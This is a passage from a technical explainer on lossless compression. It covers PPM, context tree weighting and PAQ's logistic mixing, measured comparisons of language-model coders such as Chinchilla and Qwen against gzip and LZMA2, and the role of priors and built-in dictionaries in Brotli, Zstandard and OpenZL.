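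After an escape, the coder looks at what has followed *a*, which was *b* twice, *c* once and *d* once. The escape gets a count of three. The next letter can't be *c*, because the coder would have encoded it in the longer context, so PPM can leave it out, and the remaining counts add up to six. If the coder escapes again, it uses the overall letter counts, and after a third escape it gives equal probability to each of the 251 bytes that haven't occurred.

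| Next byte | Calculation | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| b | 1/2 × 2/6 | 1/6 | 2.6 |
| d | 1/2 × 1/6 | 1/12 | 3.6 |
| a | 1/2 × 3/6 × 5/12 | 5/48 | 3.3 |
| r | 1/2 × 3/6 × 2/12 | 1/24 | 4.6 |
| Any particular new byte | 1/2 × 3/6 × 5/12 × 1/251 | 1/2,410 | 11.2 |

The exclusions make the probabilities of all 256 bytes add up to one. Without them, PPM would waste probability on a second way of encoding *c*, much as gzip wastes it on alternative copies.

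The escape probability is PPM's weak point. *Data Compression Explained* illustrates the difficulty with an urn from which someone has drawn eight blue marbles, one green and one white. The rule in the example gives a new colour a probability of 3/13 on the next draw. But a new colour seems more likely if the green and white marbles came last than if they came first, even though the counts are the same. Later PPM programs estimate the escape probability from how often escapes occurred in similar situations. Dmitry Shkarin's ppmd, which 7-Zip and WinZip use, works this way.

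PPM's escapes are a practical device and do not explicitly average over models, but they come close to the result of a Bayesian calculation. Steinruecken shows that PPM belongs to the same family of algorithms as the Sequence Memoizer, a Bayesian model with contexts of unlimited length, and that the two produce fundamentally similar results. On the Calgary corpus, a standard set of 14 test files, the Sequence Memoizer averages 2.12 bits per byte, compared with 2.34 for a PPM program from 1995 and 2.04 for one of Shkarin's from 2002.

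PPM does worst when the most useful information isn't in the bytes immediately before the one it is predicting. A single unusual byte, such as a changed digit in a date, breaks a long match and keeps PPM from using the bytes before it. In a sound recording, the lowest bits of each sample are mostly noise, so long contexts almost never recur exactly.

### Context tree weighting

Context tree weighting (CTW), which Willems and colleagues introduced, applies the mixture bound to the choice of context length. It works on bits and averages over every arrangement of contexts up to a fixed depth D.

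The contexts can have different lengths. In the paper's example, the probability of a 1 is 0.1 if the previous bit was a 1, 0.3 if the previous two bits were 10, and 0.5 if they were 00. This "tree model" has three parameters, one for each context. There are 677 such trees with a depth of at most 4, and about 2 × 10⁴⁵ with a depth of at most 8, which is more than any program could run separately.

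CTW avoids this by a recursion. For each context s, let K(s) be the KT probability of all the bits that have followed s. The coder then calculates

W(s) = ½ K(s) + ½ W(0s) × W(1s)

where 0s and 1s are the two contexts that reach one bit further back. At depth D, W(s) is simply K(s). The first half of the formula covers the possibility that s is long enough, and the second covers all the ways of splitting it further. The value for the empty context is the mixture's probability for the whole file. Each new bit changes only the D + 1 contexts that match the current position, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the file.

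With a depth of one, CTW mixes two models of the string 01010101, preceded by a 1. The model without context counts four zeros and four ones, which gives the string a KT probability of 0.00107, or 9.9 bits. The model that uses the previous bit counts four zeros after a 1 and four ones after a 0. Each of these runs has a KT probability of 35/128, so the string has a probability of 0.0748, or 3.7 bits. CTW averages the two probabilities and gets 0.0379, or 4.7 bits, which is within the one extra bit that the mixture bound allows for a weight of ½. The mixture then gives an 89% probability that the next bit is 0.

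Willems and colleagues prove a limit on CTW's redundancy compared with any tree model that fits within the depth. Their limit has three parts, which for the three-context example, a depth of 3 and a million-bit file are as follows:

- not knowing the tree costs at most 5 bits;
- not knowing the three probabilities costs at most 30.5 bits;
- arithmetic coding costs less than 2 bits.

The total is less than 38 bits. Rissanen's lower bound for three parameters is about 30 bits, so little improvement is possible. For a file of the same length and an even simpler Markov model, Ryu's limit for LZ78 allowed an excess of about 340,000 bits. The CTW limit also holds for every individual file, not just on average. A two-part code, which first sends the best tree and then the data encoded with it, would use the same 5 bits for the tree, so CTW is at least as good.

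This guarantee compares CTW with a single tree whose probabilities stay fixed for the whole file, an assumption that often doesn't fit real files. In the tests in *Data Compression Explained*, a CTW program compressed the Calgary files separately to 767,594 bytes in 62 seconds, while ppmd compressed them to 740,737 bytes in 2 seconds. When the files were joined into one archive of novels, programs and images, CTW's output grew by a quarter, to 965,855 bytes, and ppmd's grew by 2%. CTW's memory limit may explain some of CTW's increase, because the program stops adding contexts when its tree is full.

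Later versions address some of the weaknesses. Willems removed the fixed maximum depth. *Adaptive Context Tree Weighting* (2012) gives recent data more weight, and *Context Tree Switching* (2011) allows the preferred model to change partway through a file. Researchers still use the original method where its guarantees matter, for example in *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026). But all these versions use the most recent symbols as context, so CTW shares PPM's difficulty with images and tables.

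### PAQ and contexts of any kind

PAQ is a series of free compressors that Matt Mahoney began and many other programmers have extended. *Adaptive Weighing of Context Models for Lossless Data Compression* (Mahoney, 2005) presents PAQ's main advance over PPM, which is that a context can be any function of the data so far. One model might use the current word, ignoring capitalization, another the pixel above, and another the column number in a table. The column number would also predict where the hyphens go in MacKay's telephone list. Each model estimates the probability that the next bit is a 1.

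These contexts don't form a tree, so the program needs another way to combine the predictions. Probability theory alone doesn't provide one. For example, even if we know the chance of a car accident in the dark and the chance of one in the rain, the chance on a dark and rainy night could still be anything. But it seems reasonable to let the two risks reinforce each other and to give confident predictions more weight than vague ones.

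Since 2005, PAQ has done this by logistic mixing. It converts each probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which *Data Compression Explained* calls "stretching". This is 0 for p = 0.5, 2.2 for 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.99. The program multiplies each stretched value by that model's weight, adds up the results and converts the sum s back into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

With weights of ½, predictions of 0.5 and 0.99 combine to 0.91, whereas their ordinary average is 0.745. The weights don't have to add up to one, so if two models both predict 0.9 and each has a weight of 1, the combined prediction is 0.988, higher than either model's own.

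After each bit y (0 or 1), the program adjusts every weight:

new weight = old weight + λ × (y − p) × stretched prediction

The learning rate λ is typically about 0.01. Suppose two models, each with a weight of ½, predict probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 that the next bit is a 1, so the mixer's output is 0.786. If the bit is a 1, the error y − p is 0.214, and the weights increase by 0.0047 and 0.0009 respectively. If it is a 0, they fall by 0.017 and 0.003. The more confident model's weight changes more, whether its prediction is right or wrong.

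PAQ's logistic mixing often compresses better than any of the individual models it combines. A Bayesian mixture never encodes a whole file in fewer bits than its best model would, because it assigns the file a weighted average of the models' probabilities, which can't be larger than the largest of them. However, logistic mixing lacks the simple guarantee of the mixture bound.

Knoll and de Freitas worked out the architecture of one version, paq8l, mostly from its source code, because no full description existed. Paq8l uses 552 models for files whose type it doesn't recognise. Its mixer has 3,080 logistic units, or neurons, arranged in seven sets. At each bit, simple rules select one neuron from each set, using information such as the most recent byte or the length of the longest match. Each selected neuron combines all 552 predictions with its own weights, and a final neuron combines the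 seven results. The program then adjusts the output using a table based on how its past predictions compared with the actual bits. This typically reduces the error by about 1%.

The table gives results in bits per byte for some of the Calgary files. The figures for PPM and paq8l are from Knoll and de Freitas. Those for cmix, a larger program that works on the same principle, come from the compressed sizes Knoll reports in *CMIX*.

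| File | PPM (Shkarin, 2002) | paq8l | cmix v20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Far from the Madding Crowd* | 2.14 | 2.01 | 1.82 |
| Macintosh program | 2.11 | 1.45 | 1.30 |
| Seismic data | 4.16 | 3.43 | 3.34 |
| Black-and-white bitmap | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Average of all 14 files | 2.04 | 1.73 | 1.54 |

The compressed novel is only 6% smaller with paq8l than with PPM, while the compressed bitmap is half the size. We would expect this if PAQ's freer choice of contexts accounts for much of the gain. As in Rissanen's example of a scanned document, the most useful point for prediction is the one directly above, which is 216 bytes back in this file. A PPM context would have to match all 216 bytes to include it, while PAQ can use that byte alone as context.

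Mixing many predictions takes a lot of time and memory. cmix v20 has 2,090 models and needs more than a week and about 30 gigabytes of memory to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia. Decompression takes just as long, because the decoder has to repeat every prediction and every weight change.

PAQ also depends on its programmers to invent new contexts, though it can learn which ones are useful. The rules that select neurons are fixed too, and Knoll and de Freitas note that these rules may choose some neurons far too often. No one fully understands why the whole system works so well. Knoll and de Freitas could explain some modules in statistical terms, but found that intuitive explanations of others "remain elusive".

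### A neural network inside a compressor

Each neuron in PAQ's mixer is a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. For a bit y, the derivative of the log loss (in nats) with respect to a weight is (p − y) times the stretched prediction, so the weight rule moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. This is gradient descent, which developers also use to train language models. A language model's output layer is trained on the same kind of error, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome, but with thousands of possible tokens instead of two possible bit values.

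paq8l's mixer therefore qualifies as a neural network with one hidden layer, although an unusual one. In most neural networks, an algorithm called backpropagation passes the error at the output back through all the layers, so that early layers learn to be useful to later ones. In PAQ, every neuron tries to predict the next bit itself and learns from its own error. Only the selected neurons change, so each bit updates 3,864 of the 1.7 million weights in the first layer. Knoll and de Freitas compare this to a mixture of experts, a design in which a gate chooses which part of a network handles each input. In the usual version, the gate is itself learned.

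The network in paq8l also never stops training. Its learning rate stays constant, so the weights can keep adapting when a file changes from text to pictures. A language model normally compresses a file with fixed weights.

Neural compressors are older than PAQ's mixer. In 1996, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Stefan Heil developed one that used a three-layer network trained by backpropagation and took several days to compress 10 kilobytes of text. *Neural Network Compression FAQ* (Mahoney, 2000) describes a program similar to PPM that uses a neural network instead of tables of counts. This program ran about 100,000 times faster than the 1996 system.

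PAQ can also generate text, using the same predictor that compresses files. In informal demonstrations, Knoll and de Freitas trained paq8l on Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas* and had it complete sentences as a user typed. After "My name is Byron Kn", it continued with "ow how the skiff escaped from the Maelstrom's fearsome eddies". Once the user had typed the full name and started the sentence again, the program completed it with "Byron Knoll". When trained on the source files of a machine-learning textbook, it produced fragments of formulas in the right typesetting commands.

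At that time, PAQ was also ahead of purely neural models. Knoll and de Freitas cite a 2011 comparison by Ilya Sutskever and colleagues in which recurrent neural networks, which read text one symbol at a time and keep a memory of what came before, compressed better than the Sequence Memoizer but worse than PAQ8. Every winning entry until then in the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, had also been a specialised version of PAQ8.

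Bellard (2019) writes in *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* that the best compressors used neural networks mostly to mix statistics from many hand-coded models. A purely neural compressor instead has to learn its own contexts. cmix does some of both, combining hand-coded models with a recurrent network that trains by backpropagation on the file being compressed. It also uses a built-in English dictionary of 415,377 bytes, so some of its information comes from outside the file.

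Its successor, described in Knoll's *gmix*, can compress a file from scratch like PAQ or start with a model trained earlier on other data. It can also fine-tune that model on new text and continue a prompt, all on a single processor thread.

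## Language models against gzip: the measurements

Unlike PAQ, a pretrained language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text before it starts compressing a file. If the model's size is not counted, language models compress ordinary English to between a fifth and a third of the size that gzip achieves. But they decompress it thousands of times more slowly than gzip, and in many tests the text may have been in their training data.

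### Running a language model as a coder

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression*, describe a coder built around Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model from Alibaba with half a billion parameters. It works in four steps:

1. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which average about four bytes each in English.
2. The coder cuts the list of tokens into streams that it can process in parallel. A 1 MB file becomes 256 streams of about 4 KB.
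3. For each stream, the model reads the tokens so far and gives a probability to each of the roughly 151,000 tokens in its vocabulary.
4. An arithmetic coder encodes the token that actually comes next.

Tokenising loses no information, but there are usually several ways to split a text into tokens, and the encoder uses only one. The probability assigned to the other splits is wasted, just as gzip wastes probability on alternative copies that would produce the same text.

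Cutting the file into streams makes the compressed output larger because the first tokens of every stream have little or no context. When Yan and colleagues joined ten 1 MB files of Wikipedia text, which made each stream ten times longer, the result improved from 0.88 to 0.81 bits per byte. Context is limited even in a long stream, because this coder drops all but the latest 512 tokens once the context reaches 1,024.

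Yan and colleagues' coder avoids zero probabilities by dividing the total probability into 2²⁴ units and reserving one for each token. This takes up 0.9% of the total and adds about 0.013 bits per token. The coder in *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (Adams, Neubauer and colleagues, 2026) uses only 2¹⁸ units. Reserving one for every token in Qwen's vocabulary would take up 58% of them, but the coder can leave out all tokens that don't occur in the file. It sends a list of the tokens that do occur, which takes about 19 kilobytes.

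Yan and colleagues also tried recording each token's rank instead of using arithmetic coding. The top-ranked token takes 2 bits, the next three take 4 bits each, ranks 5 to 32 take 7 bits each, and any other token takes 20. The top-ranked token was correct about half the time in Wikipedia text. But arithmetic coding needs far fewer than 2 bits for a token with a predicted probability near 1, and the files came to 1.31 bits per byte instead of 0.88. Decompression was only 10% faster.

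Running the model takes most of the time, especially during decompression, which has to go one token at a time. Yan and colleagues wrote routines that always add numbers in the same order, so that the decoder computes the same probabilities as the encoder. With these routines, all their test files decompressed exactly, but both ends must use the same routines and the same type of graphics processor.

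### One gigabyte each of text, images and speech

The best-known comparison with gzip comes from Delétang and colleagues, who compressed a gigabyte each of text, images and sound. The text was enwik9, the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia as of March 2006. The images were greyscale patches of photographs, 32 by 64 pixels each, and the sound was recorded speech from audiobooks. The researchers cut all the data into 2,048-byte pieces and compressed each one separately.

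Chinchilla accepts only text, so the researchers had to convert the images and sound to characters. They removed one bit from every byte, which left 128 values that could stand for ordinary characters, and added the removed bits to the compressed output unchanged. These bits alone take up 12.5% of the original size.

The table gives raw compression rates, which do not count the size of the model. LZMA2 is the Lempel–Ziv coder in 7-Zip and can refer back much further in the data than gzip can. PNG and FLAC are specialised formats for images and sound.

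| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, whole file | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| gzip, in pieces | 48.1% | 68.6% | 38.5% |
| LZMA2, whole file | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| LZMA2, in pieces | 50.0% | 62.4% | 38.2% |
| PNG, whole file | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC, in pieces | 88.9% | 60.9% | 30.3% |
| Chinchilla 1B, in pieces | 11.3% | 62.2% | 24.9% |
| Chinchilla 7B, in pieces | 10.2% | 54.7% | 23.6% |
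| Chinchilla 70B, in pieces | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla 70B (43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech) than the revised version's table (48.0% and 21.0%). Both gaps are 4.6 percentage points, which suggests that the researchers changed how they counted some fixed overhead, not that the model's predictions changed, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. On either set of figures, Chinchilla 70B compresses images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC.

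The Chinchilla results may all be slightly too good because the researchers had probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step and rescaled those probabilities to add up to one. A working coder would also need a way to encode tokens outside that list.

According to Adams and colleagues, *Lossless data compression by large models* (Ziguang Li and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) extended the argument for pretrained models as compressors across different kinds of data.

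### Are the pieces fair to gzip?

Splitting the text into two-kilobyte pieces removes most of what gzip could copy from its 32-kilobyte window. For each piece, gzip also has to describe its Huffman tables again or use the fixed ones. Delétang and colleagues counted the header only once for the whole dataset, but splitting the text still raised gzip's compression rate from 32.3% to 48.1%. The rate for LZMA2, which can normally copy from furthest back, rose from 23.0% to 50.0%.

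Someone storing a file has no reason to split it before running gzip, so the more useful comparison is between gzip on the whole file and Chinchilla on pieces. In that comparison, gzip's output on text is about four times the size of Chinchilla's, and LZMA2's is 2.8 times the size.

With smaller models, the winner can depend on whether the conventional compressors run on pieces of the file or on the whole file. A transformer (the type of neural network used in most language models) with only 200,000 parameters, trained on part of the same Wikipedia text, compressed the text to 30.9% of its original size. This is far better than gzip or LZMA2 on pieces, but only slightly better than gzip on the whole file and much worse than LZMA2 on the whole file. On images, Chinchilla 1B beats gzip on the whole file but loses to LZMA2 and PNG, so the claim that language models beat image compressors depends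 on the two larger models.

Splitting the data into pieces handicaps language models too, since every piece starts without context. The alternative, sliding the context forward one byte at a time, would multiply the already long running time by up to about 2,000.

### How quickly the model adapts to a piece

Delétang and colleagues also measured how the compression rate changes as a compressor reads more of a piece. They tested gzip, Chinchilla 1B and a small transformer trained on Wikipedia, averaging over 100 pieces of each kind of data. In most cases, the rate fell quickly with length. The models' weights stayed fixed, so their improvement came from in-context learning, in which a trained model uses what it has read so far to predict better.

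Adams and colleagues give figures for English text with Qwen2.5-0.5B. They limited the context to different lengths, and each time the limit was reached they kept about half of it:

| Longest context, in tokens | Raw compression rate |
|---|---|
| 32 | 16.1% |
| 64 | 15.0% |
| 128 | 14.4% |
| 256 | 14.2% |
| 512 | 14.1% |

Most of the gain comes within the first hundred or so tokens, and 32 tokens are enough for a good result. After 32 tokens gzip has almost nothing to copy, which is the main reason short pieces worsen its compression much more than the language model's. The figures are for one small model and may understate the value of long contexts for larger models, or for documents that repeat the same names and phrases.

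### Why larger vocabularies helped small models and hurt big ones

A tokeniser is a simple compressor, because it replaces common strings of characters with single symbols. In theory, this shouldn't affect the final compressed size if the predictor is perfect, because by the chain rule the ideal code length of a token equals the sum of the code lengths of its characters.

Delétang and colleagues tested this by training transformers of three sizes on enwik8, the first 100 megabytes of enwik9. Some models predicted single characters, while others used byte-pair encoding, a method that builds tokens by repeatedly merging the most common adjacent pair of symbols. The table shows raw compression rates on enwik9:

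| Vocabulary | 200,000 parameters | 6.4 million parameters | 38 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 22.9% | 13.6% | 6.4% |
| 1,000 tokens | 25.4% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| 5,000 tokens | 23.1% | 17.1% | 8.7% |
| 10,000 tokens | 21.3% | 17.0% | 8.9% |
| 20,000 tokens | 19.3% | 16.4% | 9.0% |

A larger vocabulary fits more text into a context of fixed length, but it also gives the model more tokens to choose between at each step. The smallest model benefited only from vocabularies of 10,000 tokens or more, possibly because it has little capacity to learn spelling and longer tokens leave it less to learn. The larger models can learn to spell, so for them the harder choice outweighed the benefit of extra text in the context.

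The trend within each column is more trustworthy than the rates. At 6.4%, a 38-million-parameter model would compress enwik9 better than Chinchilla 70B. The model's training text makes up only the first tenth of the test file, so even if that tenth took up no space, the model would have to compress the rest to 7.1%. The figures also disagree with the paper's main results, which give 30.9% instead of 22.9% for a character model with 200,000 parameters. The paper explains neither discrepancy.

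Developers have good reasons to use large vocabularies even if compression suffers. At four bytes per token, a model makes a quarter as many predictions as it would predicting each byte separately, and the computation for a transformer's self-attention grows with the square of the context length in tokens.

### Text the model cannot have read

If a model has memorised a passage, it can encode the passage in almost no bits, but this is little evidence of how well it would compress a new file. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so it may have contained much of enwik9. Yan and colleagues tested Qwen on Wikipedia text and well-known public code, which may also have been in its training data.

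Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, reduced this problem by using text published about a year after the release of the models. The models were from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. One test file contained 1 MB of English news articles from 2026, and another contained Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, from May 2026. Greene added James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* (1939) for its unusually dense and idiosyncratic language. The results are in bits per byte and leave out the size of the model:

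| Compressor | News, 2026 | Encyclical, 2026 | *Finnegans Wake* |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.03 | 2.74 | 3.68 |
| Zstandard | 2.47 | 2.38 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.87 |

On the news articles, Qwen3-14B's output is a fifth the size of gzip's. Its 0.60 bits per byte is a compression rate of 7.5%, slightly better than Chinchilla 70B's 8.3% on Wikipedia. The two files are too different for a close comparison, but a language model can evidently compress a text this well without having memorised it. Memorisation may still have contributed to Chinchilla's result, but nobody can determine how much from these figures.

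Recently published texts can still contain old wording. News articles repeat standard phrases and background paragraphs, and an encyclical quotes scripture and earlier church documents. Some of the 2026 articles may also have been written with the help of language models, which would make them easier for another language model to predict.

*Finnegans Wake* had been in print for decades before these models were trained, yet it takes three times as many bits per byte as the news. Joyce's invented words and puns break the patterns that the models learned from ordinary English, so their advantage over gzip shrinks from a factor of five to a factor of two.

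### Small transformers trained on several kinds of data

Chinchilla and Qwen are far larger than the files in these tests. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024), Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues tested how well much smaller models could compress data if they had suitable training data. They trained transformers with up to about 20 million parameters on 165 gigabytes of text, images, sound or a mixture. The models read raw bytes, without a tokeniser.

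The researchers then compressed a gigabyte each of Reddit posts, colour photographs of celebrities and recorded speech, all from sources not used in training. Their compression rates include the size of the model weights, which adds at most four percentage points.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pretrained transformer | 21.7% | 28.5% | 48.7% |
| Bellard's transformer, trained during compression | 20.4% | 28.1% | 50.9% |
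| gzip | 39.4% | 69.8% | 81.3% |
| LZMA2 | 28.6% | 54.5% | 69.9% |
| Best specialised compressor | (none tested) | 26.0% (JPEG-XL) | 53.8% (FLAC) |

The small models clearly beat gzip on all three. The abstract also lists JPEG-XL, a modern image format, among the compressors they outperform, but JPEG-XL does better on images in the detailed results. The small transformers' figures are slightly favourable because the researchers tried many model sizes and context lengths and reported the best result on each test set.

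In this study, gzip compressed speech to 81.3% of its input size, compared with 36.4% in the 2023 experiment, although both used recordings from the same collection. Delétang and colleagues had first reduced each sound sample from 16 bits to 8, while the later study kept all 16, including the noisy lowest bits. Rates from the two studies are therefore not comparable, and the earlier figures are of little use for estimating the compressed size of an ordinary speech recording.

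Models trained on a mixture of text, images and sound compressed each almost as well as specialised models did. But the variety itself didn't improve compression, since a model trained on 33 gigabytes of text alone compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text and an equal amount of another kind of data. Small models also failed to beat standard compressors on any kind of data missing from their training, whereas Chinchilla beat them on images and speech, which were missing from its training. This difference depends on each model's prior.

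Small models can still be slow. The best model for text took more than five days to compress one gigabyte, while gzip took 102 seconds. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues did not intend their models as practical compressors.

### How slow the language models are

Yan and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on an H100, an expensive graphics processor made for data centres. The table shows their results for Wikipedia text. All compressors processed the same 1 MB files. The widely used program xz is based on the same method as LZMA2.

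| Compressor | Bits per byte | Compression speed | Decompression speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 2.98 | 14,100 KB/s | 199,300 KB/s |
| xz | 2.41 | 3,200 KB/s | 106,700 KB/s |
| Qwen with earlier software | 0.89 | 14.1 KB/s | 14.3 KB/s |
| Qwen with Yan and colleagues' software | 0.88 | 81.1 KB/s | 43.2 KB/s |

At these speeds, gzip decompresses a gigabyte in five seconds, while the faster version of Qwen takes more than six hours. The model's advantage in compressed size was slightly smaller on source code, where it used 0.58 bits per byte, compared with 1.72 for gzip and 1.38 for xz.

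A larger language model compresses better but runs more slowly, which widens both gaps with gzip. In a test on one Wikipedia file, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 compressed the text to 0.65 bits per byte but decompressed only 0.28 KB per second. Part of the slowdown comes from the set-up, because that test processed a single stream at a time and used more precise arithmetic.

The earlier software spent 68% of its decompression time on copying probabilities and arithmetic coding, rather than on running the model. For every token, the graphics processor copied about 151,000 probabilities to the main processor, which added them up to find the right interval.

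In a more extreme case, Adams and colleagues found that arithmetic coding took 97% of the compression time. The encoder already knows the next token, so it needs only that token's interval. Calculating the interval on the graphics processor and sending only those few numbers made compression 19 times faster. A decoder doesn't know the token in advance, so Yan and colleagues' decoder sends its current position to the graphics processor, which looks up the token and sends back only that token's interval. Running the model then accounts for about 80% of the decompression time, so a faster entropy coder could save at most about another 10%.

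Adams and colleagues tried two systems designed to make chatbots fast, vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, and both were slower than a standard library that calls the model directly. These systems are built to handle many independent requests, whereas compression requires the probabilities for every token in strict order.

Some of the speeds in that study are hard to reconcile. The maximum in the abstract is 181 KB/s, but the tables list about 5, 35 and 490 KB/s for similar set-ups on the same text. The conclusion also compares an 11.2-fold reduction on code with Zstandard's 3.06-fold reduction on Wikipedia text. Zstandard does better on code, with a 5.7-fold reduction at its highest setting in Yan and colleagues' tests, compared with 13.8 for Qwen.

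### Encoding several tokens at once

An ordinary language model has to run once for each token during decompression, however efficient the software. Predicting several tokens in a single run avoids this, but then the later predictions can't take into account the earlier tokens in that run.

If the next two words are equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles", an ordinary coder uses one bit for the first word and none for the second, which is then certain. A coder that predicts the two words separately from the same context must use one bit for each. The extra bit is the information that the first word carries about the second, and training such a coder cannot remove it.

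Yan and colleagues added output layers to Qwen that predict up to six tokens ahead. In Wikipedia text, the next token took 3.46 bits on average and the sixth took 8.74. Encoding six tokens per model run almost doubled the decompression speed, to 82.7 KB/s, but the compressed files doubled in size, to 1.78 bits per byte. On code, compression was worse than xz's with only four tokens per run. Better-trained layers could recover some of this loss, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

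The speedup depends on how busy the graphics processor already is. Using six tokens per run roughly doubled the speed with 256 parallel streams and multiplied it by 5.7 with a single stream. The single-stream gain could help someone who wants to read one small file from an archive, although the speed was still only 1.5 KB/s.

Nardone and Ferragina (2026), in *Diffuse to Compress*, used a different kind of model to encode several tokens at a time. A diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage, using the visible ones on both sides. Their coder starts with a passage of a few hundred tokens, nearly all hidden, and repeats three steps:

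1. The model gives probabilities for every hidden token.
2. The coder chooses some of the positions and encodes the tokens there.
3. It reveals those tokens, which become context for the next round.

The decoder follows the same rule for choosing positions, so the file doesn't have to list them. Compression was best when the rule started with the tokens the model was most certain about. This fits the New York example, because the bits wasted on a token can't exceed the model's uncertainty about it. Storing a few tokens directly at the start also helped, because it gave the first predictions some context.

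The researchers tested LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on the first 10 megabytes of enwik8. Its slowest setting compressed the text to 12.7% of its original size at 1 kilobit per second, and its fastest to 24.6% at 166 kilobits per second. Earlier coders based on ordinary language models had reached 7.9% at about 0.1 kilobits per second. The paper reports a speedup of up to four orders of magnitude, but these figures give a factor of about 1,800.

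The comparison also depends on how slow those earlier coders were. Yan and colleagues' decompression speed of 43.2 KB/s equals about 346 kilobits per second, twice that of the fastest diffusion setting, and their compressed files were 11% of the original size. This suggests that a smaller model and better software have so far increased speed more than encoding tokens in parallel has. It isn't evidence against diffusion itself, because they used a different text and a model one-sixteenth as large.

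### When the smaller file is worth the computing time

At the speeds in Yan and colleagues' table, one H100 would need about 143 days to compress a terabyte of text and 268 days to restore it. They cite *Waiting to Decompress* (2026), in which Andreas Kipf and colleagues calculate that at current prices the savings in storage take about ten years to cover the cost of computing. Cheaper processors or smaller models would shorten that period, and a company with idle graphics processors might not count their full price. For now, Yan and colleagues and Adams and colleagues both think the most plausible use is for archives that people must keep but rarely read.

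## Priors: what each coder assumes before the first byte

No compressor can shorten every file, so each one favours some files over others before reading any. Its prior is the weight it gives to each possible file, or to each possible model of the files. A language model's prior favours ordinary text so strongly that the model compresses well within the first few sentences, while gzip does so only after strings recur. This is a difference of degree, since several compressors come with a built-in stock of common strings, and the same inequalities describe how much any prior can shorten or lengthen the compressed file.

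### Where the priors come from

gzip's prior is part of the DEFLATE format. It favours files in which strings recur within 32 kilobytes, and it contains no information about English or any other kind of data.

An adaptive coder's prior consists of its starting counts, its choice of contexts and the initial weights of its mixer. Starting counts work like symbols the coder has already seen. The KT estimator starts with half a head and half a tail, so after ten heads in a row it gives another head a probability of 95%. If the counts started at 1,000 heads and 1,000 tails, the same ten heads would raise the probability only from 50% to 50.2%. PAQ's contexts let it predict a pixel from the one above it because its programmers expected people to compress images.

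A language model's prior comes from its training data. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, describe training as the repetition of three steps: pick a source, take some data from it, and adjust the weights to lower the log loss on that data. The average log loss is lowest when the model reproduces the training distribution exactly, which means predicting with a weighted average of all the sources:

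P(next symbol | context) = Σ P(source | context) × P(next symbol | source, context)

Before the first symbol, each source's weight is its share of the training data. Suppose 90% of the training documents are English prose and 10% are Python programs. If 20% of the programs but only 0.01% of the prose documents begin with "def", reading that word raises the weight of Python from 10% to 99.6%.

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) measured how many bits a learned prior saves. They trained one small transformer on sequences from coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with any probability of heads from 0 to 1. They tested both on coins of the first kind. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total log loss was 2.293 bits lower. Exact Bayesian calculations with the same two priors gave a difference of 2.290 bits.

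This is roughly what theory predicts. A coder that must learn which of two equally likely biases is right needs one more bit than a coder that knows the true bias in advance. Learning an arbitrary bias takes about 3.3 extra bits over 256 tosses.

### Dictionaries

Brotli, a Lempel–Ziv coder that Google developed for web pages, has a built-in dictionary of 13,504 strings, including common words in six languages and fragments of HTML and JavaScript. The encoder can refer to any of these strings before it has occurred in the file, and can apply one of 121 small changes, such as capitalising the first letter or adding a space. A reference to one of the dictionary's 1,024 ten-byte strings takes at most about 17 bits plus the bits for its length, while a new ten-letter word takes 80 bits with gzip's fixed tables.

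Zstandard lets users make their own dictionaries from sample files. A training program stores strings that recur across the samples, together with code tables that suit the samples. The compressor then treats the dictionary as if it came just before the file. The decoder needs the same dictionary, just as a language-model coder needs the same weights at both ends.

OpenZL, which Meta released in October 2025, uses knowledge of a file's layout. A user describes the format, for example as a table in which every record has the same fields, like MacKay's telephone list. A training program then finds transformations that work well on sample files. OpenZL might store each column separately, or replace a sorted column of numbers with the differences between neighbours. The compressed file records which transformations the encoder used, so the same decoder can read every file OpenZL compresses. In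 Meta's example, OpenZL shrank a star catalogue by a factor of 2.06, compared with 1.64 for xz.

| Coder | Fixed before the first byte | What changes during the file |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | Rules for literals and copies | Text available for copying, Huffman tables |
| Brotli | Similar rules and 13,504 common strings | Text available for copying, code tables |
| Zstandard with a trained dictionary | Strings and code tables from sample files | Text available for copying, code tables |
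| PPM or PAQ | Starting counts, contexts, mixer weights | Counts and mixer weights |
| Language model | Weights learned from a large corpus | The context only |

A dictionary contains particular strings, while a language model's weights also capture patterns, such as grammar, that apply to sentences outside the training data. Frank and colleagues' news classifier falls somewhere between the two. Its PPM models started with counts from earlier articles, so they could predict new words from familiar sequences of letters.

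### Why the lead can shrink

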